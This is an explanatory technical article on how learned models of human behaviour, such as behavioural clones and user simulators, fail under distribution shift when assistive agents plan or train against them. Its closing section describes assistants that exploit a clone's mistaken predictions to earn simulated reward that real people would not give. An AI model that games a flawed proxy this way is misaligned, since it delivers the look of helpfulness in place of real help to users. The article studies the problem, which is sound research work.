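# Distribution shift in learned models of human behaviour used by assistive agents

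## What is a learned human model, and how does an assistant use it?

An assistive agent is a program or robot that works alongside a person on something the person wants done, such as building a house in a video game or rewriting an essay. What the agent should do usually depends on what the person will do next, so designers often give it a learned human model, which is a function fitted to recordings of people that predicts what a person will do in a given situation. Most of these recordings were made before the assistant existed. Once the assistant starts to act, it changes what the person sees and can do, and the model has to make predictions about situations that the recordings may hardly contain. Statisticians use the term distribution shift for any difference between the data a model learned from and the data it is used on. Assistance is unusual in that the assistant itself can cause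 the shift.

Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, trained an assistant of this kind for Minecraft, a game about building with blocks. The player has a blueprint of a house that the assistant can't see. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses, too many to try one by one. When a player marks out the edge of a foundation, the assistant digs out the inside. When it has built the walls too high and the player breaks one of the extra blocks, it removes the rest. The player's actions are its only evidence about the blueprint, and it can use them only if it has learned how players build.

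The state is everything about the present that affects what happens next. In this game, it consists of the blocks in an 11 × 10 × 10 grid, where the two players stand and what they carry. An action is one move at one step, such as walking, placing a block, breaking one or doing nothing. A policy gives the probability of each action in every state. The reward is a number that scores each step, here +1 for placing or breaking a block correctly and −1 for doing so wrongly, and the two players share it. The horizon is the number of steps over which the rewards add up. The person's policy, h(b | s), is the probability that they take action b in state s. Nobody can write this policy down, and a learned human model, ĥ, is an estimate of it.

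The simplest way to get the estimate is behavioural cloning. Researchers record people, cut the recordings into pairs of state and action, and train a neural network by ordinary supervised learning to predict the action from the state. Training minimises the cross-entropy over the N recorded pairs:

L = −(1/N) Σ log ĥ(bᵢ | sᵢ)

Cross-entropy loss is the average penalty for giving low probability to what the person did. With natural logarithms, the penalty for a step is 0.69 if the model gave the person's action a probability of one half, and 4.6 if it gave it one in a hundred. Lower is better, but the average cannot reach zero unless people are perfectly predictable.

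The trained network, or clone, outputs a probability for each action. To simulate a person, a program draws an action according to these probabilities, updates the state and repeats. The probabilities add up to one even in states that no recorded person reached, so the form of the output does not show whether a situation is familiar. A clone's reliability therefore depends on coverage, the extent to which the training data include the situations met in use. Coverage can be limited; the Minecraft recordings, for example, consist of 18 building sessions by five people.

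### The cooking game

Much of the evidence on clones comes from a simplified version of *Overcooked*, a video game about running a kitchen. Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, designed this version to make coordination hard for two players. Two cooks share a small kitchen. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, transfer it to a dish and carry it to the serving area. Each delivery earns the pair 20 points. Dispensers supply unlimited onions and dishes. At every step, a cook can move up, down, left or right, stay put, or "interact", which has a different effect depending on what the cook is facing. Test games last 400 steps.

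There are five kitchens. In Cramped Room, the cooks keep bumping into each other. In Coordination Ring, they move round a loop and have to agree on a direction. In Asymmetric Advantages, each cook is closer to a different part of the job. In Forced Coordination, neither cook can serve a soup alone. In Counter Circuit, the cooks do better if they pass onions across the counter instead of carrying them round.

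Suppose, in Asymmetric Advantages, that the human stands near the dishes and a finished soup, while the agent faces a pot that still needs an onion. Given where each can walk quickly, the best joint plan is for the human to turn around and fetch the onion while the agent delivers the soup. But a person standing next to the dishes will probably pick one up. An agent that expects the human to follow the best plan will also go to get a dish, so both will be fetching a dish for the same soup.

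### Three uses of a human model

An assistant can consult a human model while planning. The planner takes a candidate action, predicts the person's reply and works out the resulting state. It repeats this several moves ahead, then chooses the action with the highest expected reward. The Minecraft assistant plans this way, using the kind of tree search behind AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and Go at a superhuman level. It has to predict the player's next action because the next state depends on what both of them do. *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues, 2025) describes the same scheme for self-driving cars. If the model predicts that a driver will slow down when the car edges into her lane, and the car's reward favours that outcome, the planner chooses to edge into the lane.

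A human model can also stand in for the person during reinforcement learning, in which an agent improves its policy by trial and error. Training takes far more practice than any real partner would sit through. Yang, Carroll and Dragan (2022), in *Optimal Behavior Prior*, spell out what the substitution does. Let T(s′ | s, a, b) be the probability that state s′ follows when the assistant does a and the person does b. With the person's policy fixed at ĥ, the assistant faces an environment in which

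P(s′ | s, a) = Σ ĥ(b | s) · T(s′ | s, a, b),

where the sum runs over every action b open to the person. The simulated person has become part of the environment's dynamics, on a par with gravity or the cooking time of soup, and a problem for two players has turned into a problem for one. Chat assistants fit the same description. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, treat the user's next message as the environment's reaction to the assistant's last one.

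The best response to a fixed partner is the assistant policy that earns the most expected reward with that partner. Reinforcement learning with a clone as the partner approximates the best response to the clone. How well this assistant serves a person depends on how closely the clone's behaviour matches the person's in the states that the assistant and the person reach together.

Self-play trains an agent with copies of itself as partners, so it needs no human data. This is fairly safe in games where one side's loss is the other's gain, since an opponent's mistake can only help the agent. Carroll and colleagues use two small games to show how cooperation differs. In the competitive game, the agent plans for the worst and expects 3 points, but gets 7 when the human makes a mistake. In the cooperative game, it expects 8 points because it assumes the human will make the best move, and gets only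 1 when the human does something else.

Finally, researchers use human models to test assistants, and a model that takes the place of real people in a test is called a human proxy. Carroll and colleagues divided their recordings into two halves and fitted a clone to each, one for training assistants and the other for testing them. Cross-play, which pairs agents that trained separately, tests whether an agent can work with an unfamiliar partner, but that partner need not behave like a person. In τ-bench, a benchmark for customer-service agents, a language model plays the customer, and *UserProxyBench* (2026) describes this practice spreading from benchmarks to training. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same 165 tasks and concludes that success with a simulator shows only that the agent can handle that simulator.

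### Kinds of human model

A clone assumes nothing about why people act as they do. The main alternative starts from the assumption that people choose nearly optimally. Its commonest form is Boltzmann rationality, which Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, write roughly as

p(τ) ∝ exp(β × total reward of τ),

where τ is a whole course of action and β sets how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 every course is equally likely; as β grows, the best one takes nearly all the probability. If the designer knows the reward, such a model needs no recordings of people at all, and it carries over easily to new environments. It breaks down when people are suboptimal in a consistent way. Laidlaw and Dragan imagine someone with three routes to work who takes route A four days running although route B is shorter. The Boltzmann model still bets on B for the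 fifth day, because under its assumptions the earlier choices carry no information about the next. Their own version assigns probabilities to whole policies, so that four mornings on route A raise the odds of a fifth.

*On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI* (Swamy, Schulz and colleagues, 2019) compared the two approaches in a driving simulator. Assuming that the human driver maximises a reward reduced the data needed, and the assumption remained useful even when it was partly wrong. However, the "human" was a program, and in the first comparison it matched the assumption exactly.

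Hybrid models combine a clone with the pursuit of reward. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, search for high-reward moves but penalise departures from a cloned policy. The objective is reward − λ · KL(π ‖ clone), where KL measures how far policy π departs from the clone. Increasing λ moves the result from plain reward-seeking to the clone. Researchers now call this family of methods piKL. Yang and colleagues instead start with the network of an agent trained by self-play and fine-tune it on human recordings, reasoning that people's behaviour is closer to optimal than to random.

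Laidlaw and colleagues tested all three kinds of human model in Minecraft. They measured each model's cross-entropy on the actions of real players who had an assistant, and separately had each model build houses alone.

| Model of the player | Cross-entropy | Share of house built alone in 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Near-optimal (AlphaZero) | 6.52 | 100% |
| Clone | 1.99 | 71% |
| Hybrid (piKL) | 2.20 | 91% |
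| Real players | – | 95% |

The near-optimal model predicts people badly and builds too fast. The clone predicts single actions best but falls well behind the people it imitates over a whole session, apparently because small errors accumulate. So a good cross-entropy score is weak evidence that a model will behave like a person for twenty minutes. The researchers chose the hybrid to train their final assistant.

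When the person's actions are messages, the human model is a user simulator, a language model that writes the user's side of the conversation. The easiest way to make one is to prompt an ordinary assistant model to play a user. Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) argue in *Flipping the Dialogue* that this works poorly because developers have trained such models to be clear, thorough and cooperative, which real users often are not. They instead used behavioural cloning with messages as actions, fine-tuning a model on 343,951 real ChatGPT conversations to write the user's next message from a short summary of the user's aim and the conversation so far, and to signal when the user would leave. GPT-4o, a strong assistant at the time, scored 74.6% on coding and maths problems with a prompted simulator and 57.4% with the fine-tuned one.

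Newer models have not removed the trade-off. *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (Gul, Laban and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6-Sol, prompted to act as a user, stayed on task but got past at least one of three detectors of artificial text in only 10.2% of conversations. Fine-tuned simulators sounded more natural but tended to leave out parts of the task. The paper's own simulator, UserLM-2.0, starts as a clone and is then trained to stay on task and sound natural at the same time, much like the game-playing hybrids. Its conversations meet both standards 46.2% of the time, compared with 14.1% for the best earlier simulator.

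### How the model and the user come apart

The state distribution is how often each situation occurs when a given person and a given assistant act together. Covariate shift is a change in that distribution while the person's way of acting in each situation, h(b | s), stays the same. For example, suppose a model of a driver is fitted to recordings of her motorway commute, and a navigation app then starts to send her through town. She brakes at yellow lights as she always has, but the recordings contain almost no yellow lights from which the model could learn this.

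A clone can also cause covariate shift through its own actions. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) traces this observation to 1989 work on neural networks for driving. In the paper's example, a cloned driver has learned that braking usually follows braking. It brakes once by mistake, keeps braking, and stops where no recorded driver ever stopped.

In response shift, called concept shift in statistics, the person acts differently in the same situation. This can happen when people drive cars that steer and brake themselves under the driver's supervision. *Perceived safety and trust in SAE Level 2 partially automated cars* reports that 79% of survey respondents said they always monitor the road when driving manually, compared with 62% when driving with partial automation. These are self-reports, so the true change could be larger or smaller. Response shift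 can also develop gradually. In simulator studies by Sagheb and colleagues, drivers tended to give way to a pushy self-driving car at first but learned over 36 encounters to ignore or avoid it.

The boundary between covariate shift and response shift depends on what the model takes as input. If the state includes whether automation is on, or that this car has already cut in ten times, then the change in behaviour counts as a change of situation, which is covariate shift. The distinction still matters in practice because correcting each shift takes different data. Recordings of the same people in a wider range of situations can correct covariate shift, even if no assistant was present. Correcting response shift requires recordings that show how people act with the assistant, and the most direct source is on-policy data, which records people interacting with the assistant's current version.

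Both shifts can affect the same person. A population mismatch arises when the recorded people differ from the eventual users. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) reports a study with participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, in which simulated customers were the poorest substitutes for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English. Real data sets often mix the two problems. The conversations that Suh and colleagues used to train their simulator involve only GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 and end in May 2024. A user who differs from the simulator today may therefore be a different sort of person, or the same sort of person who has since got used to better assistants. Comparing behaviour without any assistant helps distinguish these cases, because a population mismatch would still be present.

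## Why can helping someone take them outside the recorded data?

The designers of a cooking robot might start by filming people cooking alone, with a jar kept on a high shelf. The jar is on the shelf in 99% of the recorded steps and on the counter in the other 1%. The designers fit a clone to these recordings, so it learns almost entirely from steps with the jar on the shelf. The robot then uses the clone to plan. It fetches the jar early to save the cook some reaching, and the jar is now on the counter in 80% of steps. At each of these steps the clone must predict what the cook will do, but it has learned from very few examples with the jar on the counter.

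The robot can cause pure covariate shift, in which the situations a cook faces change but the cook's response to each one does not. Suppose that a cook who sees the jar on the counter opens it nine times out of ten, with or without the robot, but the clone puts the chance at four in ten. This error hardly mattered when cooks were alone because the jar was rarely on the counter, but with the robot it usually is.

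Swamy and colleagues describe the same loop in their driving simulator. The human model shapes the car's plan, and the plan determines which situations the model has to predict next. In their task, the car is in the middle of three lanes, ahead of a simulated human driver, and trucks block the middle and right lanes further on. The car does best by merging left in front of the human, who will make room. The researchers first trained their models on recordings of the human driving alone. These recordings show how the human controls speed and stays in lane, but not how the human reacts to a car that cuts in. Adding recordings of the human driving near another vehicle, which followed various paths, did not improve the neural-network model, even when there was a lot of this data.

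### How large can the error become?

Suppose an assistant has two sessions of T steps, one with a real person and one with the learned model in that person's place. Each step earns a reward between 0 and r_max, and the return is the sum of these rewards. How far apart can the two returns be?

The answer depends on how much the model's predictions differ from the person's behaviour. The usual measure is total variation, half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. It ranges from 0, when the two sets are identical, to 1, when they don't overlap. For the jar on the counter, the person's probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1 and the model's are 0.4 and 0.6, so the total variation is 0.5. Let δ(s) be the total variation between h(· | s) and ĥ(· | s), and let ε_t be the average of δ(s) over the situations that the real person and the assistant meet at step t.

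Now run the two sessions side by side, with the same random events in both. As long as they are in the same state s, one can draw the two actions so that they match except with probability δ(s). Mathematicians call this a coupling. The sessions are identical until the first mismatch, and the chance that the first mismatch comes at step t is at most ε_t. Before it, both sessions earn the same rewards. From then on they can differ by at most r_max per step, and a mismatch at step t leaves T − t + 1 steps to go, counting the current one. Adding up over all steps gives

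|real return − predicted return| ≤ r_max · Σ (T − t + 1) · ε_t,

where t runs from 1 to T. If the error has the same value ε at every step, the right-hand side is r_max · ε · T(T + 1)/2, so a session twice as long has a bound about four times as high.

The trouble is that ε_t is an average over situations with the assistant, while the designers can only measure errors on their recordings. Write d_old(s) for the frequency of situation s in the recordings and d_new(s) for its frequency once the assistant acts. Then

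error in use = Σ d_new(s) · δ(s) = Σ [d_new(s) / d_old(s)] · d_old(s) · δ(s) ≤ C · recorded error,

where C is the largest value of d_new(s) / d_old(s) in any situation. C is a coverage ratio: it is 1 if the assistant changes nothing and grows as the assistant makes rare situations common.

| Situation | Share of recorded steps | Share with the assistant | Model error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jar on the shelf | 99% | 20% | 0.01 |
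| Jar on the counter | 1% | 80% | 0.5 |
| Average error | 0.0149 | 0.402 | – |

On the recordings, the clone's average error is 0.99 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.0149, which looks excellent. With the assistant, the average error is 0.20 × 0.01 + 0.80 × 0.5 = 0.402, about 27 times as high. The coverage ratio is 0.80 / 0.01 = 80, so the inequality gives an upper bound of 80 × 0.0149 = 1.19, which is above the maximum possible total variation of 1.

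In a session of ten steps with r_max = 1 and the same average error at each step, the weights 10, 9, ..., 1 add up to 55. The bound is 55 × 0.0149, or about 0.8 reward units, with the recorded error, and 55 × 0.402, or about 22, with the error in use. The second bound guarantees nothing, because the pair can earn at most 10 units in the whole session.

Some of that excess arises because the derivation uses the sum of the errors to bound the chance that the sessions have separated, and that sum exceeds 1 by the third step. Capping the chance at 1 lowers the bound to 9.2 units, which is still nearly everything there is to earn. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, found the same looseness in the standard version of this result, known in reinforcement learning as the simulation lemma. They derived the tightest bound possible when the model's error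 stays under a fixed cap in every state. With a cap of 0.5, that bound is 9.0 units in the jar example, so a better proof still doesn't give a useful guarantee.

These are upper limits, but the actual loss can be much smaller. A wrong prediction is harmless if the assistant would have done the same thing with a correct one. Swamy and colleagues found this in an earlier driving task, in which the car tried to get a human ahead of it to move out of the way. Even when the car predicted wrongly, it nearly always expected the human to move over, so it still chose the right plan. The researchers had to design a new task in which prediction mattered more.

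### Situations with no recordings

If the jar had never stood on the counter while people were cooking alone, d_old would be zero there and C would be infinite. The recorded error would be 0.01 no matter how wrong the model was about the counter. Ross and Bagnell (2012), in *Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, derived a ratio of this kind for any controller that a planner builds from a learned model. In one of their examples, engineers fit a model of a simulated helicopter's flight to data from near the intended path, and the resulting controller flies the helicopter into regions where the model is inaccurate.

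Ross and Bagnell's bound contains a coverage ratio for the best available controller and another for the controller that the planner picks. The first ratio is unavoidable, since no method can be expected to find a good plan in regions that the data barely cover. The second arises because the data predate the chosen controller. It can be arbitrarily large, and they expect it to be large in practice because a planner favours regions where the model underestimates the cost.

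A good cross-entropy score on recorded data does not guarantee accurate predictions outside it. Ross and Bagnell use an inequality that also applies to human models: average total variation is at most √(KL/2), where KL is the amount by which the model's cross-entropy exceeds the lowest value that people's own unpredictability allows. A clone within 0.02 of that minimum therefore has an average total variation of at most 0.1. But total variation and KL are averaged over the same situations, and if those are the recorded ones, the inequality does not limit the model's error at the counter.

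*A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) presents a version of the simulation lemma that separates two sources of error: the model's inaccuracy on the data it learned from, and the difference between the policy under evaluation and the policy that collected the data. More recordings of people cooking alone can reduce the model's inaccuracy on that data, but not the difference between having an assistant and not having one.

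An assistant has to cause some shift to be useful. Suppose the reward depends only on the state of the kitchen and is never negative. The average reward is then Σ d(s) · r(s), and if the cook's habits are fixed, the assistant can raise it only by making good states more common. If no state becomes more than C times as common, the new average can be at most C times the old one. An assistant that doubles the average reward people achieve alone must therefore make at least one state at least twice as common. With C = 2, the model's error at most doubles, which need not be a disaster. The danger is greatest when people seldom or never reach the good states by themselves, but this is also when they have the most to gain from help.

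### Compounding error in a clone's own behaviour

Even with no assistant involved, a clone can leave the recorded situations through its own mistakes, like the cloned driver that brakes once by accident and then keeps braking. Ross and Bagnell bounded this effect in 2010. If each step has a loss between 0 and 1, and a clone errs with probability ε per step in the situations the person meets, its total loss over T steps can exceed the person's by as much as T²ε.

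Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020) briefly explain in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* why the loss can grow with the square of the task length. If the clone has a probability ε of making a mistake at each step, the chance that its first mistake comes at step t is ε(1 − ε)^(t−1). If it never recovers, it loses all T − t + 1 remaining steps of a T-step task. Multiplying the two and summing over t gives an expected loss of at most T²ε, and never more than T. With an error rate of 1%, the expected loss is about 0.5 for ten steps and about 37 for a hundred, which is about 70 times as large.

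In response, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. It works as follows:

1. Record an expert doing the task and fit a clone to the recordings.
2. Let the clone do the task and record the states it gets into, including the bad ones.
3. Ask the expert what they would have done in each of those states.
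4. Add the answers to all the earlier data and fit a new clone.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, then keep the clone that does best in a validation test.

In early rounds the expert can also take the controls part of the time, so that a poor clone doesn't fill the data set with states that later clones will never visit.

The researchers tested DAgger on a kart-racing game with a track that floats in space. A plain clone kept falling off, and more laps from the human expert did not help, because the laps were all alike and never showed how to recover. After 15 rounds of DAgger, the kart had stopped falling off. In *Super Mario Bros.*, the plain clone often got stuck right up against an obstacle. The expert, here a planning program, always jumped from a distance, so its recordings contained no example of how to get out of that position.

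DAgger's guarantee comes from online learning, the study of algorithms that make a series of choices and see the loss after each one. An algorithm has no regret if its average loss approaches that of the best single choice in hindsight. Each round of DAgger counts as one choice. After enough rounds, at least one clone in the series has an extra cost of about u·T·ε, where ε is now the lowest average error that any single clone could achieve over the states visited in all the rounds. The factor u is the most that one mistake can add to the cost if the expert takes over immediately after it. When recovery takes only a few steps, u is small and the extra cost grows in proportion to T. When one mistake ruins the rest of the task, u can be as large as T, and the extra cost can again grow with the square of T.

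The method also treats all disagreements with the expert as equally bad. In *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2014) imagine learning to drive beside a cliff. Once the car has gone over the edge, the expert is easy to imitate, because they just hold the wheel straight. A learner that drives off the cliff immediately could therefore score well on agreement with the expert. Ross and Bagnell's alternative lets the learner try an action, returns control to the expert and records the total penalty over the rest of the trip.

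An assistant's designers need new data from the states that people reach when the assistant is present. Ross and Bagnell's 2012 paper adapts DAgger to learned models in a way that can supply this data. In each round, the designers run the current controller in the real system, add the results to the data, refit the model and plan again. Half of each round's data comes from the current controller and half from a separate exploration policy. In the kitchen example, the robot would have to cook with real people in each round, which is slower and more expensive than refitting a clone to old recordings.

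### When cloning avoids the quadratic cost

Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that researchers had for years overstated the T² result by taking it to mean that cloning from fixed recordings was inherently worse than methods such as DAgger. They analysed cloning with the cross-entropy loss, which most people use in practice, and counted mistakes per recorded session instead of per step.

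Up to its first mistake, a clone follows exactly the path that the expert would have taken. The first mistake must therefore happen in a state that the expert visits, and the recordings show how often the expert visits each state. If the clone is unlikely to make any mistake in a whole session, it doesn't matter how badly things go after one. Let R be the largest possible total reward, n the number of recorded sessions and |Π| the number of candidate policies. For an expert who always acts the same way in the same state, the clone's return falls short of the expert's by at most

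8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / n

with probability 1 − δ (here δ is a chosen chance of failure, unrelated to the model error above). With 1,000 candidates, 1,000 sessions and 95% confidence, the shortfall is at most 8.5% of R, whether a session lasts ten steps or ten thousand. If each step can earn up to one unit, R equals T, and the loss grows in proportion to T rather than T².

Rajaraman and colleagues had proved that, in the worst case, no algorithm can keep error from growing with the square of the task's length, even if it can question the expert. This is compatible with Foster and colleagues' result because Rajaraman's setting allows the expert to follow a different rule at every time step, so a longer task means more rules to learn. Foster and colleagues get the better rate when the same parameters are used at every step, as in nearly every modern network.

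Human data rarely meet all of the paper's conditions. One condition is that the candidate policies include the expert's exact policy. This held in the paper's experiments because the expert was a neural network and the clone had the same architecture, but nothing guarantees it for a human cook. People also vary what they do in the same situation. For such experts, the number of sessions needed can again grow with the square of T, although it grows in proportion to T if no single action makes much difference to the expert's later rewards.

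But suppose that every condition holds and the clone is nearly perfect. The guarantee still fails when a new assistant joins in, because it compares the clone and the expert in the same environment that produced the recordings. From the cook's side, an assistant with policy π changes that environment to

P_π(s′ | s, b) = Σ π(a | s) · T(s′ | s, a, b),

where the sum runs over the assistant's actions a and, as before, the function T gives the chance of each next state. The argument about first mistakes no longer works. It relied on the clone having to make a mistake before it could reach a strange state, and now the assistant can take it there while the clone's record is still spotless.

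Tang, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agent Imitation Learning*, proved a result of this kind for games with several players. Their running example is a route-planning app that learns from the recommendations of an earlier version. If all drivers obey, a copy that matches the old app on every road in the recordings is just as good as the original. If one driver leaves the recommended route, the copy must make recommendations somewhere the recordings never reached. The researchers constructed a game in which the original gives no player a reason to deviate, but a copy that agrees with it in every recorded state gives one player a reason that grows in proportion to the length of the game. Even unlimited recordings would not help, because none of them contains the missing state. In the kitchen example, the clone corresponds to the copied app and the robot to the driver who leaves the route.

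Later papers have found that learning from recordings alone requires some form of coverage. *Learning Equilibria from Data* (2025) bounds the loss from cloned players with a ratio much like C, and shows that such a ratio is necessary even for a learner that knows exactly how actions change the state. *Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data* (2025) gives an example of a game with three states. One player chooses which of two states comes next, but the recordings show how to play in only one of them, so the clone can't learn the right move in the other. According to *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026), no general bound for such games shrinks to zero along with the imitation error. All of this work assumes a self-interested opponent who exploits gaps in what the clone has learned. An assistant doesn't aim to do this, so the typical outcome should be milder than the worst case, although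 training against a clone can push an assistant towards the same gaps.

Robotics researchers have also begun to separate the two causes. *Interactive Diffusion Policy* (2026) points out that the usual remedies, including DAgger, treat unfamiliar states as the result of the policy's own errors. The paper's robot also leaves the recorded states when it swerves to avoid something nearby, so its designers used states from real avoidance movements to train the part that guides it back.

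### How well does performative prediction fit?

A branch of machine-learning theory deals with models that change the data they are later applied to. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) begins with the example of a bank that predicts a high risk of default, charges the customer more interest and thereby raises the risk. In the paper's notation, D(θ) is the distribution of data that results from using a model with parameters θ. The model's performative risk is its average loss on D(θ). The model is performatively stable if refitting it to D(θ) returns the same θ.

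They illustrate this with a biased coin. A feature X is either +1 or −1, the model predicts heads with probability ½ + θX, and the true probability is ½ + μX + εθX, where ε is how strongly the prediction influences the outcome. If μ and ε are both 0.2, the best fit to data from before the model was in use is θ = 0.2. Using that model changes the coin's probabilities, so refitting gives 0.24, then 0.248, and eventually settles at the stable value of 0.25. This stable model is not the best one, because bolder predictions make the coin itself more predictable, and performative risk is lowest at θ = 0.33.

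The human model fits this framework if θ stands for the clone's parameters. The designers plan an assistant with the clone, the assistant affects which situations arise, and the new data are pairs of situation and action with frequencies

D(θ) = d_θ(s) · h(b | s).

If the user never changes, only the state distribution, d_θ(s), depends on θ. In the coin example, by contrast, the features are fixed and the outcomes respond, which *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) calls outcome performativity. The formalism can describe both cases, but that is a weak test of fit, since *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, counts even adversarial attacks as examples, and it matters more whether the theorems apply.

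Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated refitting converges on a stable model if the loss function is well behaved and a small change in θ causes only a small change in the data. Planning can easily violate the second condition. If the robot fetches the jar whenever the clone predicts a better than even chance that the cook will use it, a change in that prediction from 0.49 to 0.51 moves the jar from the shelf to the counter in most steps. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) removes this condition by proving that any algorithm with no regret on the successive data sets converges to stability, however abruptly the data respond to changes in θ. This result brings the theory close to the argument behind DAgger.

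Stability can be a poor goal for an assistant, though. Suppose the recordings contain no jar on the counter, and the clone wrongly predicts that a cook would ignore one there. The robot then has no reason to fetch the jar from the shelf. The new recordings again show it on the shelf and the clone predicts them well, so refitting changes nothing and the model is stable while the cook still reaches for the shelf. Ross and Bagnell's exploration data are meant to prevent this, provided that the exploration policy sometimes puts the jar on the counter.

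The original framework also assumes that the same model always leads to the same data, whenever it is used. But cooking fashions change for reasons unrelated to robots. *Partially Performative Prediction* (Lee and Zrnic, 2026) extends the theory to data that drift for outside reasons as well as in response to the model.

*Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2022) offers a related framework, in which both the environment's rewards and how its states follow one another depend on the assistant's policy. The framework adds nothing if the cook's habits are fixed, because they are then part of a fixed environment, and a new assistant only visits other parts of it. It becomes useful when there is response shift. *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (2024) gives the environment a memory, to represent users who adapt to a chatbot or recommender system over time.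 *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2026) allows abrupt responses, but assumes that the environment reacts only to the policy running in the current episode. This assumption fits a cook who adjusts to what the robot is doing today, but not one who has worked with several versions of the robot and expects something in between.

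## Why does training against a clone find the clone's mistakes?

An assistant such as a kitchen robot compares plans by their predicted value and carries out the one that scores highest. A plan can score highest because it is good or because the clone's predictions about it are too high, so this choice favours plans that the clone overestimates. If the robot entered unfamiliar situations at random instead, the clone would overestimate some outcomes and underestimate others, and the errors would partly cancel.

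Suppose the robot has six plans and picks the one with the highest predicted value. One plan is familiar from the recordings, and the clone correctly predicts its value of 6. The other five lead to situations that the recordings hardly cover. Each is worth 5, but the clone predicts either 8 or 2, with equal chance and independently for each plan, so its predictions are right on average. If at least one of the five predictions is 8, which has probability 1 − (1/2)⁵ = 31/32, the robot picks an unfamiliar plan and gets 5 instead of the predicted 8. It picks the familiar plan and gets 6 only when all five predictions are 2.

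| How the robot chooses | Average predicted value | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| Highest prediction | 7.94 | 5.03 |
| At random | 5.17 | 5.17 |
| Always the familiar plan | 6 | 6 |

Here, choosing by predicted value is slightly worse than choosing at random, and a wider search makes it worse still. With ten unfamiliar plans instead of five, the robot picks a wrong one 1,023 times out of 1,024.

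Decision analysts call this effect the optimizer's curse, a name from Smith and Winkler's *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). They showed that anyone who picks the option with the highest estimate should expect to be disappointed, even if every estimate is unbiased. *Valuing Winners* (2026) separates this disappointment from regret, which is the difference in value between the best option and the chosen one. In the example, the average disappointment is 2.91 and the average regret is 0.97. The cook suffers the regret, while disappointment is mainly a problem for designers who use the clone to judge whether the robot is ready.

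### How training does the selecting

In reinforcement learning, the robot practises with the simulated cook many thousands of times instead of working from a list of six plans. The algorithm makes an action more likely whenever it led to reward. Early on, the robot acts almost at random and leaves the jar in all sorts of places. Suppose the recordings contain three steps with the jar beside the sink, and the cook happened to reach for it in all three. The clone then reaches for it there nearly every time. The robot earns reward by putting the jar beside the sink, so it does so more often. A real cook might walk past the jar, but none takes part in the training.

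Yang and colleagues describe an incentive for a best response to exploit the biases of a human model, which it can find in states that two people playing together would not reach. Researchers had already met this problem in learned models of environments. *World Models* (2018), which trained agents inside a learned simulation of a video game, warned that an agent can easily find a policy that does well in the simulation but fails in the real game, usually because it visits states far from the training data.

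A model can be very accurate on its recordings and still lead a planner to the worst possible outcome. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, construct a case with one adjustable setting, t, that runs from 0 to 1. The true outcome rises in a straight line to its maximum at t₀, then drops to zero at t = 1. An analyst has unlimited data from every value of t and fits a straight line through the origin. If t₀ is 0.99 and the maximum is 1, the average squared error is only about 0.003. But the fitted line keeps rising, so the planner chooses t = 1, where the predicted outcome is 0.995 and the true outcome is 0. Choosing t at random gives 0.5 on average.

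Collecting a second data set and fitting a second line would not expose the error, because the new line would be the same as the old one. Carroll and colleagues' precaution of testing their cooking assistants with a second clone has a similar limit. A second clone can reveal errors caused by chance in the first sample, but it may not reveal errors that both clones share, for instance because neither set of recordings contains a certain situation.

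Bastani and colleagues' other example involves regularisation, the common practice of pulling a model towards small or simple effects when data are scarce. An agency sends refugees to city A or city B, and nearly everyone in the records went to B. Whether a person finds work depends on a trait x, which matters equally in both cities. Because there are so few records from A, the regularised model attributes half of x's effect to x in general and half to x in B specifically, so it predicts that x matters only half as much in A. The planner sends everyone with a low x to A, where the model predicts they will do better, but nothing improves. If one standard deviation of x raises the chance of finding work by b, the model predicts an average gain of about 0.2b per person that never occurs. Recordings of people cooking alone have a similar gap, since they don't show which of a cook's habits would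 change if someone were helping.

### Reversed rankings

A planner does harm when its model ranks a worse plan above a better one. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a model exploitable if some policy gets more reward than another in reality but less under the model. This definition also applies to human models because the assistant's environment has two versions, one with the real person and one with the clone.

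The paper proves that when the assistant can adjust its action probabilities freely, some pair of policies will almost always be ranked one way by their value with the real person and the opposite way by their value with the clone. This happens whenever a small change to a policy raises its value with one and lowers it with the other. To avoid it, every small change must move both values in the same direction, and then the two rankings are identical across all policies. The result still holds if the search is restricted to nearly optimal policies.

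Many of these reversals may be too small to matter. The paper therefore also derives a safe planning horizon, which ignores a reversal unless both the real difference and the predicted difference exceed some tolerance ε. If each step earns between 0 and 1, the horizon is safe up to

H = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2,

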